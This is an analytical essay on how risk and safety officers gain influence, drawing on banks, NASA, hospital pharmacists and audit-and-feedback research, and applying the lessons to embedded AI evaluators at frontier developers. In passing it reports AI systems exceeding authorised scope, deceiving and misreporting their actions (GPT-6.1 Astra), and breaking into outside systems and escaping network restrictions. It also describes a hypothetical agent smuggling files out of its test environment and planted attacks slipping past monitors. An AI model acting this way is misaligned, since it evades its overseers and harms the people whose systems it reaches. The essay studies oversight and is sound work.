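The index combines the officer's own standing with the board's attention. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, the evidence for the officer's standing looked weaker. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, while the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither factor had a statistically significant link to tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. Promoting a risk officer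 under an inattentive board may therefore achieve little.

It is also unclear which risks the higher-ranking officers kept their banks from taking. Banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of them.

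A cautious bank may both avoid risky bets and promote its risk officer, in which case the officer's rank would be a result of the bank's caution, not its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in their own data. Banks whose shares had the worst days during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

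The link between the index and tail risk remained when each bank was compared with itself in other years, so a bank's constant level of caution can't explain it. But a new chief executive might cut risks and promote the risk officer in the same year. To address this, the researchers predicted each bank's later index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, and used the prediction in place of the actual index. They did this because a competitor's decision in 1999 is unlikely to reflect a change in the bank's own attitude to risk years later.

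The results held up, but the method leaves some doubt because banks of similar size share regulators and markets as well as habits in appointing risk officers. The prediction was also only moderately strong in the analysis of 2001 to 2010, with a test statistic of 9.2, while researchers usually want at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't entirely explain their findings, which seems about right.

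### Whom the risk officer answers to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom banks' chief risk officers reported to. They had basic data on 372 American banks for 2006 but collected details of reporting lines for only 85, mostly large ones. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors in seven of these banks and to the chief executive in six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. Most banks at the time had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

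Between July 2007 and December 2008, the shares of the 85 banks lost 26 per cent on average. After allowing for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose officers reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than the 72, while those whose officers reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. For an otherwise average bank, that is roughly the difference between losing 2 per cent and losing 54 per cent. Return on equity over the two years was about 10 points higher than the 72 for the first group and 17 points lower for the second.

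Differences that large are suspicious in a sample of 13 banks. If one of the six had lost an extra 60 points through a bad bet unrelated to its risk officer, the average for the six would have fallen by ten. The grouping is also odd. Of the 85 banks, 31 had a risk officer on the executive board, but only 11 of those 31 appear in either reporting group. Executives normally report to the chief executive or the board, so some of the other 20 banks may not have disclosed whom their risk officer reported to.

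A risk officer's seat on the executive board made no measurable difference to a bank's share returns. All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive had such a seat, and their banks did worst. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect what a risk officer says. An officer whose pay and position depend on that chief executive will also find it hard to keep objecting.

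Among banks, having a board risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as one with no committee. The average committee met about four times.

Cause and effect are harder to separate here than in the larger study. The reporting lines existed in 2006, so the crisis can't have produced them, but a board that asks to hear directly from its risk officer probably already worries about risk. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical instrument to address this.

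They also expect a powerful risk officer to cost a bank some profit in good years. Ellul and Yerramilli found no such cost. Banks with a higher index tended to earn more on their assets in ordinary years too, although shareholders rewarded them only during the crisis. An AI developer's directors may have less reason than a bank's to pay for caution, because much of the harm from a misbehaving model can fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face.

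### NASA's safety offices and the programmes that funded them

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

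NASA twice reorganised its safety work after a disaster. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices at headquarters and at the space flight centres, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the investigating commission recommended a safety chief who would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters safety office that July, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes and centres for funds.

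In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits government for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities whose safety they were supposed to check. NASA did not centralise the funding, and the board that investigated the Columbia accident found the same problem 13 years later. A safety manager who needs a programme's money to hire staff has a reason to avoid conflict with that programme, even if the manager formally reports to someone outside it.

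While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers studied the foam strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the team was well led and had the right expertise, but that its charter was vague and it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board considered this the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the damage. An embedded evaluator who understands a flaw but can't reach the people deciding on a release would be in much the same position.

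NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. In 2002, a task force had proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight, so that it could stop any launch by withholding its key. The board thought the scheme was imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations.

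The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority with complete control over NASA's specifications and over waivers, the permissions to depart from them. It also called for a safety organisation with line authority over every level of safety oversight. *Organizational Structure*, part of NASA's follow-up to the accident, quotes both recommendations. The board predicted that people inside the agency would resist its changes.

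Low rank explains only part of what went wrong. Safety staff often accepted critical risks without proper analysis even when they had the tools for it, and they kept quiet in meetings where their job was to speak up. In the 1990s NASA also cut costs, pressed for more flights and handed much of its inspection work to a contractor. Nobody can tell from one accident how much an independently funded safety office would have changed. The investigators also knew the outcome when they chose which weaknesses to stress.

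### Who can stop a release at an AI developer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the job to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and this officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Before going ahead, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Sam McCandlish, who answered METR's findings in November 2026, held the post early on. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in 2024.

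A co-founder in the safety post is much harder to ignore or dismiss than a hired safety manager. But a co-founder who is also chief science officer shares responsibility for the research that the post may require him to stop, and his wealth depends on the company's success, so the safety role has little independence despite its high rank. Anthropic's in-house critics, such as the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose draft critique METR read, are further removed from the decision but have less power over it.

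Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership may accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee, to which Transluce will deliver its findings, oversees the leadership. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's power to halt releases a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

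This power is more secure than one based on company policy alone, because OpenAI would have to answer to two states for removing it. By the standard of the bank studies, the committee is well placed because it sits above the chief executive. But its members are part-time outside directors, including its chair, Zico Kolter, who is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. They depend on employees to tell them about problems in time to act, and the bank figures suggest that a committee that seldom meets is of little use.

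At Google DeepMind, the authority lies with internal councils. The chief operating officer co-chairs one on responsibility and safety, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads another on the risks of highly capable AI. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds will become generally available only after the appropriate governance body has judged the safety case adequate. The councils' leaders are executives of the company that wants to release the model, so anyone who objects has to persuade colleagues.

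All three developers have rewritten these policies more than once. A safety officer whose right to block a release comes only from such a policy could lose it in the next revision, which the officer's own superiors might approve.

### Resources promised and withheld

OpenAI's superalignment team shows that a high position may guarantee little. The company announced the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and, at the time, a member of its board. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

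By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had become a lower priority than products. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised fifth of computing power. If that is right, a public pledge and a chief scientist's backing were not enough to make the people who allocated chips week to week keep the promise.

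The episode is a poor test of the effect of rank alone, though. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and left the board when Altman returned, so the team lost its most powerful supporter over a dispute about who should run the company. Demand for OpenAI's products was also growing quickly, and every team was competing for the same chips.

Staff with less standing have described similar difficulties. Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to demonstrate results where managers rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues whose knowledge they needed. Raising a problem carried considerable personal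 risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Higher rank would help with some of these problems, since a senior manager can insist on time before a launch and is harder to punish for asking. But it wouldn't make ethical harms easier to measure. The interviews also predate the present safety organisations at frontier developers. They record how the work felt to the people doing it, with no comparison group of ethics staff who had more power.

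### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, and the model had done worse on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

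In this case OpenAI accepted its own staff's finding, even though that meant holding back an improvement customers would have noticed. Astra was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become less likely to give up on a difficult task before finishing it. Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within permitted limits as hard to get right. The embedded assessors had no part in the decision, because OpenAI did not announce their programme until November.

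Jain publicly gave the reasons, but the press accounts do not identify who made the decision. Jain may have had the power to block the release, or may have given advice that Altman followed. Altman may also have decided before hearing Jain's advice.

He had other reasons to scrap the launch. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and gained access to an Australian health database that summer. Altman had also publicly backed a slower pace of development earlier that month. Another incident after a launch would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few customers want to hand their files to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

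Days before, OpenAI had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 20 September an agent in training, built on a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, had got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The delay may have had a technical cause, or the person who saw the alert may have had to find someone senior enough to halt an expensive training run. Executives can take weeks to decide on a release, but the authority to stop a run is of little use unless someone on duty has it.

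After shelving the release, OpenAI plans to investigate why the model's behaviour got worse and to keep refining it, Digital Trends reports. If its safety staff object to a later version that Altman wants to release, that will be a harder test of how much influence their rank gives them.

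## Influence without rank

By the time OpenAI's staff found that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, the company had already trained the model and planned its launch. OpenAI listened to them, but they had a head of safety systems to speak for them, and after a summer of incidents the company could hardly risk another. Embedded evaluators and most in-house safety staff take no part in such decisions. Hospital pharmacists and corporate risk managers are often in the same position, and researchers have studied how some of them persuaded busy colleagues to change course.

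### Before the order is written

A hospital pharmacist usually checks a prescription after the doctor has written it. If there is a mistake, the pharmacist has to find the doctor, who has moved on to another patient, and ask for a correction. Earlier research had found that prescribing errors happened mainly because doctors lacked essential information about the drug or the patient when they wrote the order, according to *Outcomes-Pharmacist interventions reduce drug errors by 66%* (1999). A pharmacist who is present when the doctor writes the order can supply that information.

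Between October 1994 and July 1995, Lucian Leape of Harvard and his colleagues tested the effect of adding a pharmacist to doctors' rounds in an intensive care unit at Massachusetts General Hospital. The pharmacist could recommend changes as the doctors discussed treatment and prescribed drugs. *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999) compared the unit with its own earlier record and with a second unit that had no pharmacist on rounds. Harm caused by prescribing errors fell by 66 per cent, the Harvard Gazette (2000) reported, while it hardly changed in the second unit. The doctors accepted 99 per cent of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations.

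The acceptance rate alone would prove little, but the researchers also found that injuries to patients fell. However, the study covered only one unit in one hospital and did not assign the pharmacist at random. In a second study, at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit in autumn 2000, preventable drug harm was 78 per cent lower when pharmacists joined rounds on general medical wards, according to *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003). The ward with the pharmacist on rounds had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, so part of the benefit may have come from the additional staff member.

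Embedded evaluators should not expect the 99 per cent acceptance rate that the hospital pharmacist had. The doctor and the pharmacist both want the patient to recover. Changing a dose takes seconds, and the patient's condition will often show within days if the change was wrong. The hospital was also projected to save $270,000 a year. An AI developer that delays a release loses weeks of sales, and nobody sees any disaster that the delay prevents.

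The pharmacist's timing is easier to copy. The closest equivalent to a ward round at an AI developer is the meeting where researchers choose the tasks and rewards for a training run. An evaluator there can mention a problem before the choice is made, when nobody has to admit a mistake. METR's team at Anthropic might hear about such a meeting from the engineers involved. Apollo's team at OpenAI, which is allowed to talk freely only with approved employees, would find it harder to attend.

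The pharmacist also knew things about drugs that the doctors did not. Embedded evaluators may know more than the engineers who design training runs about how models evade monitoring software, especially if they have attacked such software at another company, though they will rarely understand a training run better than those engineers do.

### One warning at two dates

Suppose a developer plans to train an agent by rewarding it for finishing tasks. An evaluator reads the plan and worries that the agent will learn to exceed its permissions, because nothing in the scoring discourages this. The figures below are invented.

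During the design stage, two engineers could spend two weeks adding a penalty to the scoring, and researchers could test the change on a small model. That would cost $200,000 and wouldn't delay the launch, because the main run hasn't started.

The managers do nothing, and the evaluator raises the same concern a week before release. Tests now show the agent exceeding its permissions. To fix this, the developer would have to repeat the last stage of training, at a cost of $10 million, and delay the launch by six weeks, losing $5 million in sales each week. If it releases the flawed agent, the developer will lose $30 million, and its customers and others will lose $70 million.

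| | During design | A week before release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | $0.2 million | $40 million |
| Chance that the released model has the flaw if nobody acts | 20% | 90% |
| Developer's expected loss if it ignores the warning | $6 million | $27 million |
| Everyone's expected loss if it ignores the warning | $20 million | $90 million |

Managers who consider only the company's interests should accept the first warning, since $6 million is far more than $200,000. They should reject the second, even though the evaluator's evidence is much stronger, because $27 million is less than $40 million. If everyone's losses are counted, the company should act both times.

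Early warnings are more often wrong than late ones. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being right, four out of five concern flaws that would never have appeared. Acting on all five would still cost only $1 million, a fortieth of the cost of one late correction. But each change takes four weeks of an engineer's time, so an evaluator who brought fifty warnings to the design meeting could delay the run, which would make acting on them expensive.

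The late warning can still achieve something if the evaluator offers more than one remedy. An evaluator who says only "don't release it" may get nothing. But if the developer could halve the expected loss by spending $2 million to launch the agent with much narrower permissions, even selfish managers would agree, because that would reduce the expected loss by $13.5 million.

The narrower launch still leaves an expected loss of $45 million across everyone affected. Adding the $2 million brings the total to $47 million, compared with $40 million for the delay if retraining removes the flaw completely, so the delay remains the better choice overall. If an evaluator proposes the compromise first, the managers have a reason never to discuss the delay.

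Most current embedded work falls between these two dates. METR, for instance, will sample successive versions of an OpenAI model during training. Correcting a problem halfway through a run wastes some of the computing power already used, but the company may not yet have promised customers a launch date.

### Tools that managers come to use

An evaluator can get involved in a decision early only if someone mentions that it is coming. For *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years to see how they got and kept decision-makers' attention. They examined the personal connections that risk managers built and "toolmaking", their term for how risk managers adopt, use and rework the instruments of their job, which might include scoring methods or standard reports.

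Experts in a bank compete for executives' attention with everyone else who has information to offer. Hall and colleagues concluded that toolmaking was central to how experts compete, and that earlier accounting research had focused too much on formal structure and personal connections. Their long field study covered only two banks, so it can't show how much influence a good tool brings on average and is better suited to showing how that influence develops.

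Mikes (2014), one of the three researchers, described that process closely at two companies outside banking. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* draws on 25 interviews at a Canadian power utility and 44 at a family-owned toymaker, and uses invented names for both companies and their managers.

The utility, "Electroworks", had paid four consulting firms in turn to assess its risks but did not act on any of their reports. The head of internal audit, "Robert Lewis", then took over with a team of two. He ran half-day workshops in which managers voted anonymously, from one to five, on how much damage a risk would do, how likely it was and how well existing controls would contain it. The managers decided what the numbers meant. Every year, the finance chief reviewed the scale for financial damage and the head of regulatory affairs reviewed the scale for regulatory damage. For an oil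 spill, a finance manager might vote four because the last one had cost $10 million to clean up, while an environmental specialist voted three, and each could see why the other disagreed.

Lewis's team then worked with the investment planners to bring the method into the budget. Engineers who wanted money for a project had to work out how much risk it would remove per dollar spent, and the company ranked projects by that figure. This gave engineers a reason to learn the method. By 2004, engineers and top managers were so used to it that the company dissolved the investment planning department but kept the risk team.

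The toymaker's risk officer, "Carl Hirschman", failed several times first. Managers threw his team out for talking in risk-management jargon. His first two databases didn't work. In 2009 he asked senior managers to discuss four scenarios based on material from the World Economic Forum, but they set the resulting report aside. *Toolmaking in Risk Management* describes risk managers at two Canadian organisations who also worked tentatively towards a tool, in their case for measuring risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation will accept, while the wider profession was still confused about the term.

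Hirschman eventually decided that the scenarios had failed because they weren't the managers' own. In the new version, managers based the scenarios on their own worries and spent the last hour of every session agreeing "who is doing what by when" on the most urgent issues. By 2013 the company was holding 23 sessions, which affected 21 business plans and identified 136 issues for action. Mikes reports that the plans changed as a result, but not how many of the 136 actions managers completed.

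Both companies later moved the risk officer's post further from the chief executive, but it kept its influence. Mikes concludes that calls to bring risk officers into the top executive ranks may be misguided. The bank studies suggest the opposite, since banks with higher-ranking risk officers tended to do better. But those studies measured losses, while Mikes measured how far the risk officers' methods had spread, largely from interviews with people who used them. Lewis may not have reduced the number of accidents at the utility. Mikes also chose two officers who had succeeded, so the comparison leaves out any who were equally humble but failed.

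Both officers relied on the authority of the board or chief executive. When a manager at the toymaker was late with a risk update, Hirschman pointed out that the board would take the missing update as a sign that the manager had lost control of the risk. The manager spent three hours of his Christmas holiday filling in the forms. At the utility, much of the work of Lewis's successor came from the chief executive, who would ask managers how their plans could go wrong and send him those who couldn't answer. An AI developer's chief executive could support embedded evaluators in the same way by asking, before each training run, what they had said about the plan.

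Managers also sometimes welcomed Hirschman's advice because he told them they were taking too little risk. Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management* that good risk management lets a company take on riskier projects. At an AI developer, winning support this way has drawbacks. Engineers will be grateful for a better monitor because it catches bugs in their agents, but the company may then feel safe giving those agents more freedom. Evaluators who are popular because they help launches go smoothly may find it hard to say that a launch should not happen.

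AI developers might find it useful to have a set of tests that engineers can run overnight on each new version of a model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which includes helping researchers debug training runs, comes closest to this. The evaluator would have to keep some tests private, because engineers who adjust a model until it passes every test they can see may fix only its behaviour in those tests.

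Time is a bigger obstacle. Lewis took about four years to make his method a normal part of budgeting, and Hirschman took about six to get scenarios into the business plans. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and Apollo's assignment lasts four months. In-house staff have enough time to build tools that their colleagues rely on. An outside body could build them too if it kept coming back.

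### Findings worded as actions

Doctors regularly receive criticism from people who can't order them to change. In what health researchers call audit and feedback, someone measures a professional's performance, compares it with a standard and shows them the result. This is close to what an evaluator does for a developer, and the evidence on it is much stronger than the evidence on pharmacists or risk managers. The 2026 edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* combines 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81 per cent of the studies, and almost half of the studies dealt with prescribing.

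Feedback has a modest effect on average. Across 177 studies that compared feedback with none, professionals who received it followed the recommended practice 6.2 percentage points more often (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). For example, doctors who would otherwise follow a guideline with 60 patients in 100 would follow it with about 66. That average gives more weight to larger studies. The unweighted median improvement was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the outcomes did not improve or got worse.

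Feedback was associated with larger effects when its figures described the recipient's own work instead of the team's, and when they compared that work with the best performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average colleague made no significant difference. Effects were also larger when the feedback involved a respected local colleague whom the recipient already knew, when people could discuss it as well as read it, and when it came with a specific plan for improvement. Professionals who had been doing badly improved more.

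The reviewers got most of these results by comparing trials that had a feature with trials that lacked it, after adjusting for how well the professionals were doing at the start and what other help they received. Trials with an action plan may have differed in other ways, for example by tackling easier problems. The reviewers call for further studies to confirm the pattern. The evidence is better for two features, comparing professionals with their peers and helping them identify the most important problems, because some trials directly compared feedback with and without them.

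Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. Perhaps researchers repeated feedback where the problem was hard to fix, or perhaps recipients stopped reading it. Either way, an evaluator who gets no response to a finding can't assume that sending it again will work.

The advice about specific plans is the easiest for an evaluator to follow. Suppose a report states that "monitoring of internal agents has significant gaps". A manager can agree and still do nothing, because the statement contains no task to assign. The evaluator could instead make specific claims and proposals, so that a manager who disagrees has to reject a particular one. For example, the evaluator could write that the monitor does not read commands that agents run on remote machines, and that 14 of 40 planted attacks got through that way. The evaluator could add that the logging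 team could include those commands within a week, and that the evaluators will then repeat the 40 attacks.

Hirschman's team would have disagreed with part of that advice. One member, a former project manager, held that a risk manager who knows the solution should "keep your mouth shut". Hirschman reasoned that the risks belonged to the managers, and that he would start to own those risks if he advised or corrected them. Cochrane's reviewers found no significant benefit when recipients helped to write the plan. The difference may arise because there is usually a known remedy for a doctor who prescribes too many antibiotics, but not for a toymaker wondering whether to expand in Asia. An evaluator can reasonably propose the logging fix and leave the researchers to work out how to train a model not to deceive.

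Some findings have no simple remedy, but evaluators still have to report them. METR objected that Anthropic lacked evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Addressing that objection required better evidence, which might take months to gather.

Comparing developers with the best performers among them might work well, because their executives watch each other closely. METR has attacked the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies agreed, it could run the same attacks at each and tell the weaker one how far behind it was. Confidentiality would probably prevent METR from sharing any detail about how the stronger monitor worked, but a single percentage might be enough to start an argument inside the weaker company.

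Feedback on an individual's work is harder to imitate. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and if a finding is addressed to all of them, each can easily leave it to the others. Naming the team that owns the code is a partial substitute. An engineer whom that team trusts is a closer equivalent to the respected colleague. If the evaluator convinces that engineer first, the team will hear about the problem from one of its own.

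### Predictions that others can check

Doctors can learn which pharmacists to trust because patients soon get better or worse. Hirschman had a similar advantage at the toymaker. In one June report to the board, he warned that the company might miss its target for the first time since 2005. The finance chief phoned to object that 11 per cent growth was not in jeopardy. Hirschman replied that consumer sales had grown by 8 per cent so far that year, and the finance chief let the warning go through, though he still disagreed with it. Everyone would know by the end of the year whether the company had met its target. Even this test can be unfair to the person who gives the warning, because if managers act on it and then reach the target, the warning will look mistaken.

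Waiting to see what happens rarely shows whether an evaluator was right about the largest risks from AI. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in its first year, and the developer releases it anyway. If the estimate is right, there is a 99 per cent chance that no disaster happens that year, and the managers may then remember the evaluator as an alarmist. If the true chance were 5 per cent, the year would still pass without a disaster 95 times in 100, so a quiet year is almost no evidence about who was right.

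Evaluators can build a record of accurate predictions by starting with smaller claims. Before testing a monitor, they could write down that it will miss at least 10 of 40 planted attacks, and everyone would know that week whether they were right. METR's three-week stay at Anthropic dealt with weaknesses of this kind, and the company patched some of them. The researchers could also test the worry about the agent's scoring by training one small model with the proposed penalty and another without it. Without that comparison, a developer that took the early advice would never learn whether the change was necessary.

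A well-calibrated evaluator who makes twenty such predictions, each with 70 per cent confidence, should be right about fourteen times. One who was right every time would have been underconfident, and one who was right only eight times would deserve less attention. But skill at breaking monitors is weak evidence of good judgement about catastrophes, so a manager could accept every small finding from an evaluator with an excellent record and still reasonably doubt that evaluator's warning of a catastrophe.

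## Who holds the contact between evaluator and developer

An evaluator's good record helps only with people who know about it, and the developer can decide whom the evaluator talks to. A counterpart is the person on the other side of a working relationship, such as the engineer whom a METR employee asks about a training run. Each relationship has an owner, the person or team that both organisations recognise as in charge of it. The owner decides what passes through the relationship and who else may use it. An engineer can own it personally, or the company can give it to a liaison, an employee who deals with the evaluators on everyone's behalf.

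### One finding sent two ways

Suppose embedded evaluators discover that an agent in training has learned to smuggle files out of its closed test environment by hiding them in requests to a server it is allowed to download software from. The security team has to close the route. The training team has to find and change whatever rewarded the behaviour. The policy team, which applies the company's safety rules and drafts its risk reports, has to decide whether to tell the board or a regulator.

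If the company insists on a liaison and the evaluators send that person their report on a Monday, the liaison reads it on Wednesday and sends the three teams a summary on Thursday. The summary leaves out the agent's transcripts because some recipients don't have permission to read them. Each team has two questions, and the second depends on the answer to the first. Relaying each question and its answer takes two working days, so the teams can start work on the Wednesday of the following week, seven working days after the evaluators sent the report.

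If the evaluators can write to each team directly, all three teams read the full report on Tuesday, get their answers the same day and start on Wednesday, five working days sooner. The agent may be running throughout those five days.

Direct contact can also go wrong in another way. Security closes the route on Wednesday morning, so the agent can't repeat the behaviour when the training team tries to reproduce it on Thursday, and the team decides that nothing needs changing. The policy team hears from security that the leak is closed and records the matter as settled. Nobody is working on the agent's tendency to look for ways out, which remains. A liaison following all three teams could have asked the training team to copy the agent and its environment before security touched the server.

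A liaison also filters. This helps when evaluators send forty minor points a month, and does harm when the liaison misjudges an important one. Suppose the liaison forwards a finding like this one 80 per cent of the time, and the teams always act on what the liaison forwards. All three teams then act in 80 per cent of cases, and none of them acts in the other 20 per cent. If the evaluators write directly, and each team independently takes up the finding with the same probability of 0.8, the results are:

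- all three teams act: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51
- no team acts: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

On these numbers, a liaison is better for a flaw that all three teams must fix together, while direct contact is better for a warning that only has to reach one of them. Real teams talk to one another, so a security engineer who takes the finding seriously will often bring in the other teams. This makes direct contact look better than the calculation suggests.

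A liaison protects the company's secrets, because fewer employees talk to the evaluators and one person knows what the evaluators have heard. But a liaison also makes it harder for employees to speak to the evaluators in confidence. An engineer who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning can hardly do so through a colleague who may answer to that manager.

Evaluators who work through a liaison know whom to ask when nothing happens, but the liaison usually can't give orders to the security team and may end up apologising for other people's delays. With direct contact, nobody is responsible for the whole, because each team answers only for its own part. A developer could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by letting evaluators write to the teams directly and copy one named employee. That employee would decide the order of the work but couldn't hold anything back, and would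 need enough rank to make one team wait for another.

### Whose contact it is at the evaluator's organisation

The evaluator's employer also has to choose whether a contact belongs to one evaluator or to the whole team. Suppose an engineer has confided in one evaluator over several months. If the contact stays personal, the engineer will probably keep speaking freely, but the evaluator's colleagues can't check whether the evaluator has understood correctly. If the contact belongs to the team, everyone on it can use what the engineer said, but the engineer has to trust strangers.

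Secrecy rules tend to limit contact with developers to a few people. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality that covers its relationships with developers as well as technical information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer METR is working with, and they use a codename. The policy limits what a careless or disloyal employee could leak, but it also leaves few colleagues who could take over a contact at short notice. Restrictions on sharing information between METR's six staff at Anthropic and their METR colleagues have the same effect.

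One compromise is to share the facts with the whole team but let only one or two people know who supplied them. An evaluator might record for the team that a monitor was switched off for two days in May, but tell only one colleague which engineer mentioned it. If the evaluator leaves, that colleague can still ask the engineer further questions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, so almost any employee can hold a contact with the team, except on excluded subjects such as model architecture. OpenAI keeps more control over contact with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names for the list of approved contacts, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

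OpenAI also has a say over what Apollo publishes from its conversations with OpenAI staff. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because an engineer can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But to get an attestation, Apollo has to show the claim to the engineer's employer, which may then work out who made it. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous would do better to tell Apollo where to look. If Apollo finds the same thing in the training records, it needs no attestation and doesn't have to mention the engineer.

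Some of Apollo Research's contacts at OpenAI predate the rules. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work, including tests of OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers who have worked together on such a project know whom to ask about a strange result, but OpenAI's list determines whether they may still ask that person during the embedded work.

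Transluce must raise any dispute about its working conditions with a point of contact at OpenAI before appealing to anyone more senior. A contact who knows the evaluators can appeal has less reason to delay or ignore a complaint.

Companies sometimes also add a reviewer at the end of the work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's account before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. Even if the researchers on both sides agreed about a result, METR would still need approval from staff whose main concern was OpenAI's reputation or legal position.

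### Interviews without the company in the room

METR's October 2026 principles, *Our approach to working with AI companies*, ask developers to allow private interviews with their staff. Employees may leave out a manager's mistakes if that manager or a liaison is in the room.

A private interview hides what an employee said, but the company may still know that it took place. If managers read a criticism in a report and know only which four people the evaluators interviewed, they would give each a 25 per cent chance of being the source. With twenty interviewees, the chance would be 5 per cent. Interviewing employees who have no complaints therefore protects the ones who do, unless only two people knew the fact behind the criticism.

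Private interviews would do little good if evaluators had to avoid the questions that staff were afraid to answer in front of a manager. METR's interviews for its November assessment of Anthropic already left out some sensitive topics.

Private testimony can also be unfair to the company. An engineer may misremember or bear a grudge against the manager concerned, who isn't there to reply. Before they publish, evaluators can check the claim against records and ask the company to respond, without revealing who made it.

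### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

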